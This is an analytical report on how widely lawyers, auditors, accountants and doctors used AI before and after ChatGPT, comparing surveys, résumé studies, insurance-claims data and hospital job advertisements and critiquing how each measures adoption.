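A lawsuit shut ROSS, an AI research service, before it was clear whether lawyers wanted such tools. Its closure is therefore poor evidence that they didn't, though people sometimes cite it that way. It is better evidence that a newcomer struggled to get the data it needed when its largest rival owned the best of that data.

### Lawyers who didn't know they were using AI

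All the adoption surveys above miss AI use that respondents don't recognise as AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Tech Use Is Common, But Do Lawyers Understand It?* (2020) found that most respondents at law firms and company legal departments used technology that probably contained AI or machine learning, but only a third knew that their organisation did. The rest were unsure or believed it didn't. A year earlier, Bloomberg Law had asked 487 people directly whether they used AI tools. About a quarter said yes, 54% said no and a quarter didn't know.

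In the ABA's 2019 figures, none of the lawyers at firms of 10 to 49 reported that their firm had AI tools, yet 62% of them had used legal analytics, which is software that searches court records for patterns such as how a judge tends to rule. Across all firms, 49% had used it. Some of these products rely on machine learning and others mostly count things, and few users could tell which. In the 2022 figures, 57.8% of lawyers said they didn't know whether their firm was using or considering AI, or didn't know enough about AI to answer.

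Litera, which sells such software and so has an interest in the argument, points out that firms with modern e-discovery tools or Westlaw were already using AI, whether they said so or not. In a January 2020 article, MyCase went further and predicted that at least half of all lawyers would use AI tools daily within three or four years, "even if they don't realize" it, a forecast that is very hard to get wrong because it counts people who don't know they are using AI.

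Applying Bloomberg Law's ratio to the ABA's survey for the same year gives a crude correction. If only a third of the lawyers whose firms used AI knew it, the 7% for 2020 becomes 21%. Surveys that named a type of tool, so that lawyers didn't have to recognise it as AI, gave similar figures, with 19% for predictive coding in the ABA's litigation survey and 27% for contract or document tools at Lex Mundi's firms. The agreement is partly luck, because the surveys covered different people, but it suggests that the ABA's headline figures understated the use of these tools by a factor of two or three. Even so, roughly three quarters of lawyers weren't using them.

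Before ChatGPT, probably no more than about one in four lawyers knowingly gave a machine part of their work. For a forecaster, this share is more useful than a much broader count of every lawyer whose search engine used machine learning, because better-ranked search results don't change much about a lawyer's day. On the broader count, most US lawyers were probably AI users by 2021, when 53% used Westlaw, which left little room for a jump after ChatGPT.

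## How far did AI spread in accounting and auditing before ChatGPT?

Lawyers bought AI mostly from start-ups, one firm at a time, while in accounting the Big Four (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) did much of the investing themselves. By 2016 they were announcing AI programmes for their audits. There seems to have been no annual survey of accountants' AI use like the ABA's survey of lawyers, so the evidence comes from the firms' announcements, a regulator's inspections, interviews with partners, and résumés.

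In March 2016 KPMG's US firm said it would apply Watson, IBM's AI system, to its services, particularly audits. Auditors usually test a sample of a client's transactions and draw conclusions about the rest. The announcement (IBM, 2016) raised "the possibility of a larger percentage of the data" being analysed, with auditors teaching the software to refine its assessments over time. KPMG executive Marc Macaulay's job was to develop a national AI strategy for the audit practice, according to the firm's *Game Changer* (2016). By June the Watson agreements also covered the UK and Australia, according to Technology Decisions' *KPMG Australia calls on IBM's Watson* (2016). Macaulay warned that audit firms that didn't invest would be unable to deliver the quality their clients required (KPMG, 2017). Deloitte's head of audit innovation told the Journal of Accountancy that AI would dramatically change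 the profession in the coming years.

Some large audit firms did have AI products. Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, mention KPMG's use of Watson on banks' commercial loan files, an EY tool that detected fraudulent invoices with a reported accuracy of 97%, and Deloitte software that extracted information from legal documents. They also cite a press report that three of the Big Four had invested more than $9 billion in AI and automation. That figure is a poor guide to AI spending because automation includes a lot of ordinary software.

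### What UK inspectors found

Auditors could test every entry in a ledger long before they had AI. The *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) from the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, dates the standard tools for this to about 2005, after the requirement to test ledger entries came in. The six largest UK firms all used such tools routinely in audits of 2015 accounts. Most of these tools followed preset rules, so they don't count as AI.

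Five of the six firms didn't yet use data analysis tools routinely in the other parts of an audit that inspectors usually examine. The firms were investing heavily, but none could give the regulator reliable figures on use. Some could tell which teams had opened a tool, but not whether it had produced any audit evidence. One firm publicly reported that it had launched a tool, but later told the regulator that the tool was still a pilot at the time. Firms had a motive to sound advanced, because UK companies now had to put their audits out to tender regularly and wanted to hear about technology in the bids.

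The Financial Reporting Council's *AQR Thematic Review* (2020) found that data analysis without machine learning had become normal at all six firms, but machine learning had not. For audits of accounts to December 2019, one firm said it had deployed machine learning, one was piloting it and four were still researching it. Two firms were piloting language-processing tools that read contracts, and four were researching them. The most widely deployed new technology was the smartphone app, which auditors used mainly when counting a client's stock. Nearly four years after the Watson announcement, the UK was still far from the 30% of audits that the World Economic Forum's respondents expected AI to perform by 2025.

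### Counting AI specialists on résumés

The largest study of AI in US auditing relies on résumés instead of asking firms what they use. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest US audit firms, covering 2010 to 2019. They searched each job record for terms that earlier research had linked to AI jobs, such as "deep learning" and "TensorFlow" (a toolkit for building machine-learning models). They counted someone as an AI worker in a job if its title or description was AI-related, or if the person earned an AI patent, publication or award while in it.

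By this measure, AI workers rose from 0.08% of staff in 2010 to 0.39% in 2018, and were 0.37% in 2019. Given the total staff in the data, that is roughly 120 people in 2010 and 1,150 in 2019. They were very few compared with the number of auditors, but their share of staff was higher than in any other industry except information. More than half of them were in New York, California, Washington, Illinois and Texas.

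Fedyk and colleagues also asked whether firms whose share of AI specialists had risen faster over the previous three years did better audits. Their main sign of a bad audit was a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. They compared clients in the same industry and year, adjusting for size, debt, growth and other characteristics. They reported results for a rise of one standard deviation, a typical gap between one case and the average. This was only 0.07 percentage points, or 28 more AI specialists at a firm of 40,000 people.

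A rise of this size went with a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement. The reduction was 1.4% for the most serious restatements and 0.3% for those involving the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Audit fees were 0.9% lower a year later, about $24,000 on the average fee of $2.63 million, and 2.1% lower after three years. Accounting staff numbers did not clearly change for two years, but were 3.6% lower after three years and 7.1% lower after four. All of that drop was among junior staff, whose numbers were 11.8% lower after four years.

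Several checks supported the results on restatements. General data analysis skills listed on the résumés did not predict fewer restatements, and neither did AI specialists at the client. The reduction in restatements was larger for older clients, which have probably accumulated more data.

This result still needs caution. The equation predicts the probability of a restatement directly, so the 5.0% seems to mean percentage points. That would cut an average client's risk from 14% to 9%, and it is hard to believe that 28 people in a firm of 40,000 caused that drop. The specialists are more likely a sign of a much bigger programme of software and training, and perhaps of a better-run firm. All of a firm's clients in a given year also share the same AI score, but the calculation of uncertainty treats them as separate cases. With only 36 firms in the data, the results are probably less certain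 than they look.

### What the partners said

Fedyk and colleagues interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest US audit firms between November 2021 and January 2022. All but one said their firm used AI extensively in audits. The uses they named included finding anomalies and signs of fraud, matching invoices to orders, and reading contracts and leases. They thought AI suited retail best because the industry has so many small, similar transactions.

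Firms had as many as 30 to 40 AI tools available. Central teams developed most of them, and some were compulsory. Partners were expected to use the tools on at least two or three clients, and this counted towards their performance reviews. For a partner with ten clients, meeting that minimum would mean using AI on 20% to 30% of audits, and for only part of the work on each.

The main barrier partners named was a shortage of trained people. One said that building a tool was relatively easy, but "it's scaling and deploying that takes the most effort". One firm had decided to retrain all 60,000 of its employees. Most partners said AI investment began between about 2010 and 2012, and some thought it had levelled off in the previous year or two, just before ChatGPT.

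These accounts differ greatly from the UK regulator's findings two years earlier. Real progress or differences between countries may explain part of the gap. Different definitions of AI probably explain another part, since the partners' list included software that turns scanned documents into text. The partners may also have overstated their use, since they sell audits and five of the 17 led their firm's technology nationally. The UK regulator had already found audit teams overstating their use of such tools to clients, so "extensive" is best read as "available throughout the firm".

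A less senior group gave a less confident answer. *The robots are coming …but aren't here yet* (2021) describes a survey of 90 US public accounting professionals in a range of firms and positions. The respondents said that neither they nor their clients used machine learning extensively, and their answers varied most with firm size. They did expect AI to change their daily work significantly within five years, or by about 2026.

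### More auditors or fewer?

Law and Shen used the same method of identifying AI workers from résumés but reached a different conclusion about jobs. They had about 407,000 résumés from 648 offices of 163 US audit firms, covering 2011 to 2019. They counted an office as using AI from the year it hired its first AI employee, then compared the change in its number of auditors with the change over the same period at offices that had not yet hired one. This removes fixed differences between offices, such as New York always being bigger than Tampa.

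| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of AI adoption | Rise in the AI share of a whole firm's staff over three years | An office's first AI hire |
| Comparison | Firms whose AI share rose less | Offices with no AI employee yet |
| Jobs | 3.6% fewer accounting staff after three years, 7.1% after four | 4.3% more auditors |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year, 2.1% after three | No detectable change |
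| Restatements | Fewer of every kind tested | Fewer serious ones, no fall overall |

Law and Shen found the extra jobs among junior and mid-level auditors, while the numbers of tax advisers and consultants didn't change. None of the 11 audit partners they interviewed said AI had replaced auditors or would do so, and several said their firms had hired more people because business had grown. The partners said fees hadn't fallen because the tools were expensive, auditing standards still applied in full, and pay had gone up.

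Part of the disagreement about jobs comes from wording. Fedyk and colleagues compared the growth of accounting staff across firms. If staff at most firms grew by 20% over three years, a "3.6% decrease" means that a firm with more AI grew by about 16%. Law and Shen point out that slower growth isn't the same as fewer jobs. In Fedyk and colleagues' own data, the total workforce roughly doubled over the decade while the share doing audit and tax work fell by 11%, so the number of accountants almost certainly rose.

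The two ways of measuring adoption could explain more of the difference in results. Suppose a firm with ten offices hires 20 AI specialists, all in New York, to build a ledger tool for the whole firm. Fedyk and colleagues would count the entire firm as moving towards AI, while Law and Shen would count only the New York office. The other nine offices may then serve as Law and Shen's comparison group, even though their auditors use the same tool. If the tool lets every office hire fewer juniors while New York happens to be expanding, Fedyk and colleagues would correctly find that the firm grew more slowly than its rivals, and Law and Shen would correctly find that the AI office grew faster than the others.

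When Fedyk and colleagues measured AI workers by office instead of by firm, the link with restatements became much weaker, and it mostly disappeared once they took the firm-wide share into account, as one would expect if specialists in a few cities served everyone. But partners in Law and Shen's study said that local offices decide whether to use the central tools, so having an AI employee in the office may matter. Law and Shen's results also held when they counted adoption from the whole firm's first AI hire, so the choice between office and firm can't be the full explanation. Even at firm level, though, their measure records only whether a firm has any AI employees, so it treats a firm with one the same as a firm with 300.

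Neither result on jobs is strong. Law and Shen found that Fedyk and colleagues' estimate may not hold unless the calculation adjusts for both firm size and Big Four membership, which overlap heavily. They acknowledge a different problem with their own estimate, which is that an office that expects to grow may hire auditors and AI staff at the same time. To address this, they used the local supply of information technology graduates to predict which offices would hire AI staff. The effect stayed positive but was implausibly large, implying that AI more than doubled the number of auditors. The safest reading is that AI neither cut nor created many audit jobs in the 2010s.

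The studies' findings on fees are closer than they seem, because a study can easily miss a fall of about 1%. Both also find fewer serious errors, but Law and Shen's estimate of a 125% improvement in restatements involving the SEC can't be literally true, and it shows that estimates of rare events are rough.

### A few large adopters and many small practices

Accounting was more concentrated than law, and this shaped how AI spread. The Big Four together employed an average of about 185,000 people in the US, including consultants, according to Fedyk and colleagues' data. Firms this large can pay for their own developers and spread the cost over thousands of audits. Law and Shen found that in 2019 AI workers were about three times as common at the Big Four as at other audit firms, and that a Big Four office was 12 percentage points more likely to hire one, other things being equal.

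Audit work was also more uniform than legal work. Every audit has to follow the same standards and include a test of ledger entries, so a central team could build one tool and use it for many clients. The UK regulator found in 2017 that auditors took up tools more often when head office pushed a few than when teams could choose from a long list, because teams happy with their old methods saw no reason to change.

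Early use of AI was confined to big firms, and mostly to their auditing. Smaller audit firms relied more on outside software, according to the partners, and often shared the cost of developing tools with the AICPA, the profession's US association. The smallest practices mostly do tax returns and bookkeeping, for which the big firms' audit tools were of little use. ScaleFactor, a start-up, said it used AI to automate small businesses' bookkeeping, but Forbes reported in 2020, as Law and Shen recount, that accountants had been completing customers' books by hand.

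All of the Big Four employed AI specialists and had produced AI tools well before ChatGPT, so adoption among the largest auditors was close to complete when measured by firm. The share of individual accountants using AI was much lower, and the gap between the two measures was wider than in law. A forecaster who followed only the Big Four's announcements would have thought the profession was years ahead of where most of its members were.

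## How far did AI spread in medicine before ChatGPT?

Companies generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software in the US that helps with diagnosis. The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has allowed onto the market, so forecasters could count medical AI products. By 2023 the list had more than 500 entries, but few of those devices had reached many patients.

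The FDA's list of AI devices has kept growing. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) counts 1,016 devices in February 2025, 778 of them in radiology, and Knowable Magazine puts the total at about 1,400 in early 2026. But a place on the list shows only that a company may sell its device. Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, explain that most makers only had to show that their product was substantially equivalent to an older one, which often had no AI in it. They also searched for the makers in a US government database of companies' payments to doctors, which includes even free lunches, and could match only 95 of the 390 firms on the FDA's list. Their matching missed some, but device companies routinely buy doctors meals, so many of the others probably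 weren't promoting their devices heavily.

### What doctors billed for

Companies rarely disclose how often doctors use a device once it is on sale. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu and colleagues tried to find out from insurance claims. Nobody kept a full list of the billing codes for AI, so they searched the code descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and read insurers' policies to see which products each code covered. They counted a code if the maker or a third party, such as an insurer, described the product as AI, but dropped any code that doctors also used for products without AI.

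That left 32 codes for 16 procedures. Wu and colleagues searched for these codes in a database of 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023. The first AI code came into use in 2018, and 11 billion of the claims date from that year or later.

| Procedure | Billable from | Claims by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease (blood flow) | 2018 | 67,306 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2021 | 15,097 |
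| Plaque in the coronary arteries | 2021 | 4,459 |
| Liver scan analysis | 2021 | 2,428 |
| The other 12 procedures together | 2022 or 2023 | 2,220 |

The database contains 91,510 claims for AI, or about one in every 120,000 since 2018. It covers roughly 40% of all US claims, mostly for privately insured people under 65. The national total was therefore higher, but AI would still have been a tiny fraction of medical billing.

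Only two procedures passed 10,000 claims. The most used, sold by HeartFlow, builds a 3D model of the heart's arteries from a CT scan and calculates how well blood flows through them. It had a head start of more than two years, while half of the 16 procedures had been billable for 374 days or less. The second examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes and can give a diagnosis without a doctor. It became billable on the same day in January 2021 as the next two procedures, so an earlier start doesn't explain its lead over them. Of those three, only the eye test had a standard price from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

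Wu and colleagues also found that claims for AI came from 2,182 of the 22,704 zip codes (US postal areas) with at least one hospital or similar provider. Providers had billed for AI at least once in 71% of zip codes with an academic hospital and 9% of the rest. The share was 14% in metropolitan areas and 3% elsewhere, and 18% in high-income areas and 9% in others. Because a single claim was enough to count, areas that bill more for all kinds of care were more likely to be included. Academic hospitals tend to be large, which probably explains part of their lead.

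### Fast growth from almost nothing

Doctors' use of billable AI software grew quickly from 2018 to 2023 but remained rare. In Liao and colleagues' study of nearly 16 million privately insured adults, doctors used such software 335 times in 2018 and 6,939 times in 2023, an increase of about 83% a year. Only 8,272 of these adults, or about one in 1,900, had any such service over the six years.

The number of Medicare patients who received AI services rose even faster, from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. Part of the rise may come from a single Mayo Clinic trial of software that looks for heart problems in electrical recordings of the heartbeat. Almost 40,000 Medicare patients had that service in 2023, the first year in which doctors could bill for it. Without them, the rise is about 25-fold instead of 41-fold.

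Doctors still used little AI in 2023, but their use was growing so fast that a forecaster who looked only at the growth rate could have predicted that AI would soon be everywhere. If use among the 16 million adults studied by Liao and colleagues kept growing by 83% a year, it would reach 1.6 million services a year, or one for every ten adults, in about 2032. At 50% a year, it would take until about 2036.

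The share of law firms with an AI tool in production barely rose in three years, from 10% to 11%, which suggests either that the firms that wanted these tools already had them or that the rest were waiting for something better. By contrast, a steep rise from a tiny base suggests that adoption is at an early stage, but it is almost no help in predicting how far the tools will eventually spread.

There are also reasons not to extend this curve very far. Three quarters of the uses that Liao and colleagues counted were coronary blood flow analyses, which are only useful for patients who may have heart disease, so their use is likely to level off well before it reaches one adult in ten each year. Some of the growth also came from new billing codes, which could make a hospital's existing but unbilled use of a tool look like growth.

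The level and growth rate of AI use in the billing record would have helped little in predicting what happened after ChatGPT, because the record covers a different kind of product. Bergman and colleagues note that, as of 2025, the FDA had not authorised any AI device that used a large language model.

### What the bills leave out

Claims miss most of the AI in radiology, where most of the devices are. As with the bleed detectors, most of it has no billing code of its own. Wu and colleagues list other gaps:

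- The billing code for computer-aided mammography doesn't distinguish modern AI from software of the 1990s.
- Medicare pays for some stroke-detection software through a separate scheme for new hospital technology.
- The manufacturer GE builds AI into some of its X-ray machines, and hospitals don't bill for it separately.
- Hospitals pay for the prediction tools in their patient record systems as part of a software subscription.

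For these uses the best evidence comes from surveys, most of them of radiologists.

| Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 133 people, mostly managers of imaging departments | About 25% of hospital radiology departments had adopted machine learning |
| 2018 | 675 members of the European Society of Radiology | 20% used AI |
| April to May 2020 | 1,861 respondents to an American College of Radiology survey | 33.5% used AI |
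| Published June 2022 | 690 radiologists, European Society of Radiology | 40% had practical experience with an AI tool |
| May to August 2022 | 491 US hospitals | 44% used AI for medical imaging |
| January to March 2024 | 572 members of the European Society of Radiology | 48% used AI |

The main survey of AI use among US radiologists dates from 2020, and Ridley's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* reports its results in detail. The survey put use at 33.5%, but that represents 493 people, who are only 26.5% of the 1,861 respondents, presumably because several hundred skipped the question. True use was probably lower still, since the researchers suspected that some respondents had counted the older mammography software as AI.

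Among radiologists who didn't use AI, about 72% had no plans to buy it and 80% saw no benefit in it. Among users, 94% said the software performed inconsistently and 95% wouldn't trust it to run without supervision, yet most were satisfied with it overall. These answers are compatible if radiologists used AI as an extra check, since a detector that sometimes misses a bleed can still be useful when a person reads every scan anyway.

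In the 2017 survey that AuntMinnie reported, most hospitals and imaging centres said they intended to use machine learning before 2020. The results from 2020 suggest that many didn't. Plans in Europe look more reliable, though slow to be carried out. In 2018, 30% of the European respondents were planning to use AI, and by 2024 the share using it had risen by 28 percentage points. Different people answered each time, so the similar figures may be a coincidence.

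*Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports the last of these surveys. The survey is probably the source of the estimate, quoted in a Works in Progress article on US radiologists, that 48% of radiologists use AI at all. If so, the figure doesn't describe Americans, since 535 of the 572 respondents were in Europe and only three were in North America. Only 350 were fully qualified radiologists. Just 2% of the people invited took part, and Zanardo and colleagues think they were mostly people already interested in AI. The survey also took place more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) gives a better idea of AI use in Europe before ChatGPT, although "practical experience" is broader than current use, and more than half of those with experience worked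 at academic institutions.

Pew's hospital survey was the closest to ChatGPT's release, ending about three months before it. Pew sent the survey to 3,300 hospitals, and its *Methodology* (2025) reports a response rate of 15.8% and a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, so it doesn't account for any bias from hospitals with AI being more willing to answer. AI was in use at 54% of hospitals with more than 100 beds and 35% of smaller ones.

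The 44% figure overstates how much AI these hospitals had. Only about a quarter of all the hospitals reported using FDA-cleared products, and 82% of that quarter had only one or two, so at most about 5% of all the hospitals reported three or more. The true share may be higher, because another 35% of the hospitals with AI didn't specify whether the FDA had cleared what they used. About 62% of the hospitals with cleared products used them only for patients aged 22 and over.

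By mid-2022, perhaps four in ten US hospitals had some AI for reading or sorting scans, and roughly a third of radiologists used it. Radiology had far more AI products on sale than other specialties, so the share of all doctors using AI was probably much lower. As in law and accounting, adoption looks far higher when measured by the share of organisations using AI than by the share of work done with it.

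### Why hospital job advertisements look so different

Under 3% of hospitals advertised an AI job between 2015 and 2018. In *Machine Learning in Healthcare?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis report that 1,479 of 1.84 million hospital advertisements asked for AI skills, or about one in 1,250. The rate was one in 174 in finance and insurance and one in 88 in professional, scientific and technical services. The last category includes software consultancies as well as law and accounting firms, so its higher rate doesn't prove that lawyers were ahead of doctors.

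Clinical jobs made up 60% of all hospital advertisements, but only 105 of the advertisements asking for AI skills were for clinical jobs, while 965 were for administrative ones. The pattern appears to have lasted. *The Slow Revolution* found AI skills in only 0.11% of 13.8 million hospital advertisements from 2015 to 2023. Research and information technology jobs were roughly nine to twelve times as likely as administrative jobs to ask for AI skills, while clinical jobs were less likely than administrative ones.

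Under 3% of hospitals had advertised AI jobs by 2018, but 44% were using AI by 2022. Four years of growth explain some of the difference, but most hospitals with AI also bought it ready-made. In Pew's survey, 11% of the hospitals with AI said they used tools developed in-house, either alone or alongside cleared products. That is about 5% of all hospitals, fairly close to the share that advertised AI jobs, so job advertisements may be a tolerable measure of how many hospitals were building AI.

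Goldfarb and colleagues also found that hospitals that paid doctors a salary, instead of paying them for each service, were more than twice as likely to ask for AI skills in a given job advertisement, after adjusting for hospital size and other characteristics. This held for clinical and administrative jobs but not for research jobs. One possible reason is that doctors who run a hospital don't want to hire people to build software that could replace them. But in Brookings' *Why is AI adoption in health care lagging?*, Goldfarb and Teodoridis accept that doctors in charge might just understand better what AI can't yet do. There are too few advertisements to tell which explanation is right.

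Teaching hospitals were no more likely than others to ask for AI skills, after adjusting for size and location. This seems to conflict with the claims study's 71% figure for academic zip codes, but that study did not adjust for hospital size. The adjusted result supports the suspicion that academic hospitals led on AI billing partly because they are big.

### Radiologists' numbers and pay

The number of radiologists and their pay both rose over the same period. In 2025, US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places, 4% more than the year before, and the share of radiology jobs that were vacant was at an all-time high, according to Works in Progress. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is likely to grow by at least 26% over the next three decades.

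Works in Progress puts radiologists' average pay at $520,000 in 2025, which made radiology the second-best-paid medical specialty. The $571,000 quoted earlier presumably comes from a different survey. The $520,000 figure is 48% higher than in 2015, but consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same decade, so the real increase was only about a tenth.

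## What happened to adoption after ChatGPT?

In the ABA's 2023 survey, its first after ChatGPT's release, 11% of lawyers reported using AI, about the same share as in the years before. A year later the figure was 30%. By early 2026, more than 60% reported using AI in most surveys of US lawyers and doctors, though definitions of use varied considerably.

The State Bar of Texas (2026) surveyed Texas attorneys about AI in 2024 and again in 2026. *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI* (So, 2026) reports the results of a National Association for Law Placement (NALP) survey of 2022 US law school graduates. For doctors, the best source is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the third in a series.

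Companies that sell AI products ran the other surveys. One is 8am, which makes MyCase and other software for small law firms, and LawSites (2026) reported its results. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) gives the highest US figure. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) covers law, tax, corporate and government offices, and Thomson Reuters (2025) gives figures for the two earlier years.

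| Survey | Who answered the latest one | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA, in LawSites | 512 US lawyers in private practice | Using AI tools, with "AI" left undefined | 11% in 2023, 30% in 2024 |
| State Bar of Texas | Texas attorneys | Using AI | 30% in 2024, 62% in 2026 |
| 8am, in LawSites | Over 1,300 legal professionals, 83% of them at firms of one to five lawyers | Personally using general-purpose generative AI for work | 27% in 2024, 31% in 2025, 69% in 2026 |
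| NALP, in So | 1,302 US law graduates of 2022 | Using AI at work "frequently" or "occasionally" | 48% in winter 2025–26 |
| Bloomberg Law | More than 700 lawyers | Using AI at work | 83% in 2026 |
| Thomson Reuters | 1,514 people in law, tax, corporate risk and government | Working for an organisation that uses generative AI | 12% in 2024, 22% in 2025, 40% in 2026 |
| American Medical Association | 1,342 US doctors | Using AI in their practice for at least one purpose on a list | 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024, 72% in 2026 |

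The 8am and Thomson Reuters figures carry the year of publication. Both companies collected their latest answers in autumn 2025.

### Lawyers

The ABA's 30% is probably too low. In 2024, 22% of its respondents said they knew too little about AI to say whether their firm used it, and another 18% didn't know. Half of the remaining 60% reported AI use. The unsure group was larger in 2022, at 57.8%, so some of the growth in reported use since then may come from lawyers learning that their firms already used AI. The ABA's survey of lawyers is the longest-running, but it also appears to be the least up to date, with its latest figure from 2024.

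AI use also spread to solo lawyers. None in the ABA's 2022 survey reported using it, but 18% did in 2024. Over the same two years, the share at firms of 100 or more lawyers rose from 23% to 46%.

8am's jump from 31% to 69% in one year looks suspiciously steep. The earlier survey had over 2,800 respondents, about twice as many as the later one, so the mix of people may have changed. Law360's *The 2025 AI Survey* (2025) found that more than half of US law firm attorneys were already using generative AI, up from less than a third a year before, which suggests a steadier climb. Over two years, though, 8am's rise from 27% to 69% is not far from the rise from 30% to 62% in Texas. Adoption also grew well beyond what 8am's respondents had planned. In its 2025 survey, 29% of non-users expected to adopt AI within a year, which would have brought the total to only about 51%.

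How a survey defines a user affects its adoption rate more than who sponsors it. In NALP's survey of graduates, 48% used AI frequently or occasionally, 30% had access to AI tools but rarely used them, and 22% never used AI. Adoption in that survey was therefore 48% or 78%, depending on whether rare users count. In 8am's survey, 28% used generative AI every day, another 31% used it several times a week, and 19% never used it. 8am sells AI tools and NALP doesn't, yet the shares who never use AI differ by only three points.

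Other surveys fit this pattern. *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) reports that 54% of 409 Canadian law graduates used AI regularly, 30% rarely and 16% never. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law firm attorneys used AI at least once a week, and 47% used it three or more times a week, up from 27% a year earlier. By early 2026, about half of North American lawyers were using AI regularly and about four in five were using it at least occasionally. Bloomberg Law's 83% is credible as a figure for at least occasional use.

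LexisNexis' *Scaling up* found that 94% of 543 UK legal professionals had adopted AI in mid-2026. LexisNexis sells legal AI, so this figure is best treated as an upper limit.

### Doctors

The most quoted figure for doctors' use of AI, 81%, is too high. The American Medical Association got it by adding the 72% who used AI for at least one purpose to the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. A chart in the survey report labels the total "any awareness or use", but the association wrote in its summary that over 80% "currently use AI in a professional context" and that this was double the share in 2023.

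The 81% also isn't directly comparable with the 38% from 2023. It includes unsure doctors among the users, whereas the 2023 survey didn't separate them from non-users, so they were presumably counted in the 62% with no AI in their practice.

The rise from 38% to 72% is sounder, with one qualification. In 2026 the association lengthened its list of possible uses from 15 to 17, which gave doctors two more chances to say yes. This matters only for doctors who used nothing else on the list, so it can't account for much of a 24-point rise since 2024. The seven most common uses in 2026 were all on the earlier list too:

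| Use of AI in the doctor's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
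| Helping with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The largest increases were in reading and condensing text, which large language models do well and bleed detectors couldn't do. Use for notes and documentation, where doctors have ambient scribes (software that drafts a note from the consultation), grew more slowly from a higher base. Help with diagnosis, the use closest to the products on the FDA's list, rose by five points. With more than 1,100 doctors in each survey, that is more than chance would easily produce, but the increase was small. Most of the growth in medicine came from doctors using AI for new tasks, and only a little came from later adoption of the older tools.

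No single use of AI had reached 40% of doctors by 2026. The average number of uses per doctor rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. This average seems to include doctors who don't use AI, since the seven uses in the table already add up to 1.8 per doctor. Dividing it by the share of doctors who use AI gives about 2.9 uses per user in 2023 and 3.2 in 2026, so most of the increase came from new users.

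### Accountants

Accounting again has the least evidence on adoption. In Thomson Reuters' latest survey, 34% of respondents at tax firms said their organisation used generative AI, compared with 41% at law firms and 47% in companies' legal departments. All three figures are probably too high, because Thomson Reuters drew the sample from its own lists and included only people familiar with AI.

The best field study of accountants is Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025). They worked with a company whose software uses generative AI to sort a business's transactions into accounts, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. They also surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025. The survey can't show how many accountants use AI, because almost all of the 277 either worked for the partner company or used its software (*Some good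 news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*, 2025). The survey is more useful for learning how AI affects an accountant's week.

Accountants who used AI served 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. They also logged 21% more billable hours, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*, and closed a client's monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and more on talking to clients and checking work.

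AI can't have caused all of these differences. Freeing 8.5% of a week makes room for about 9% more clients, not 55%. Most of the gap must have another cause, most likely that busy accountants with many clients had the most reason to adopt the software. Choi and Xie also ran a small pilot experiment that avoids this problem by assigning AI help at random. The accountants with AI sorted transactions faster and more accurately, though the task was much narrower than an accountant's job.

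The software attached a confidence score to its suggestions. Senior accountants stepped in more often when the score was low, while juniors were more likely to accept a doubtful suggestion. Senior accountants also used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which record income or costs before any money moves. According to *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025), AI had left audit, tax strategy and valuation largely untouched. The new tools reached bookkeepers, whom the Big Four's audit software had not reached, before they changed much for auditors.

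Billable hours measure what accountants charged, not what they earned, so the study leaves the effect on pay open.

### Staff moved faster than their employers

People often illustrate the gap between personal and firm-wide use with two numbers from 8am, 69% and 34%. ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training* (2026) presents them this way. The 69%, though, is for general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, while LawSites' fuller account gives the 34% as the share of firms that had adopted legal-specific tools. The matching pairs show a smaller gap:

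| Type of tool | People who use it | Firms that have adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 69% | 46% |
| Legal-specific | 42% | 34% |

Even the 23-point gap between personal and firm use in the first row is odd, because 45% of 8am's respondents were solo practitioners, for whom the two should be the same. Either some solo lawyers use ChatGPT without thinking of their firm as having "implemented" anything, or the gap at larger firms is much wider than 23 points.

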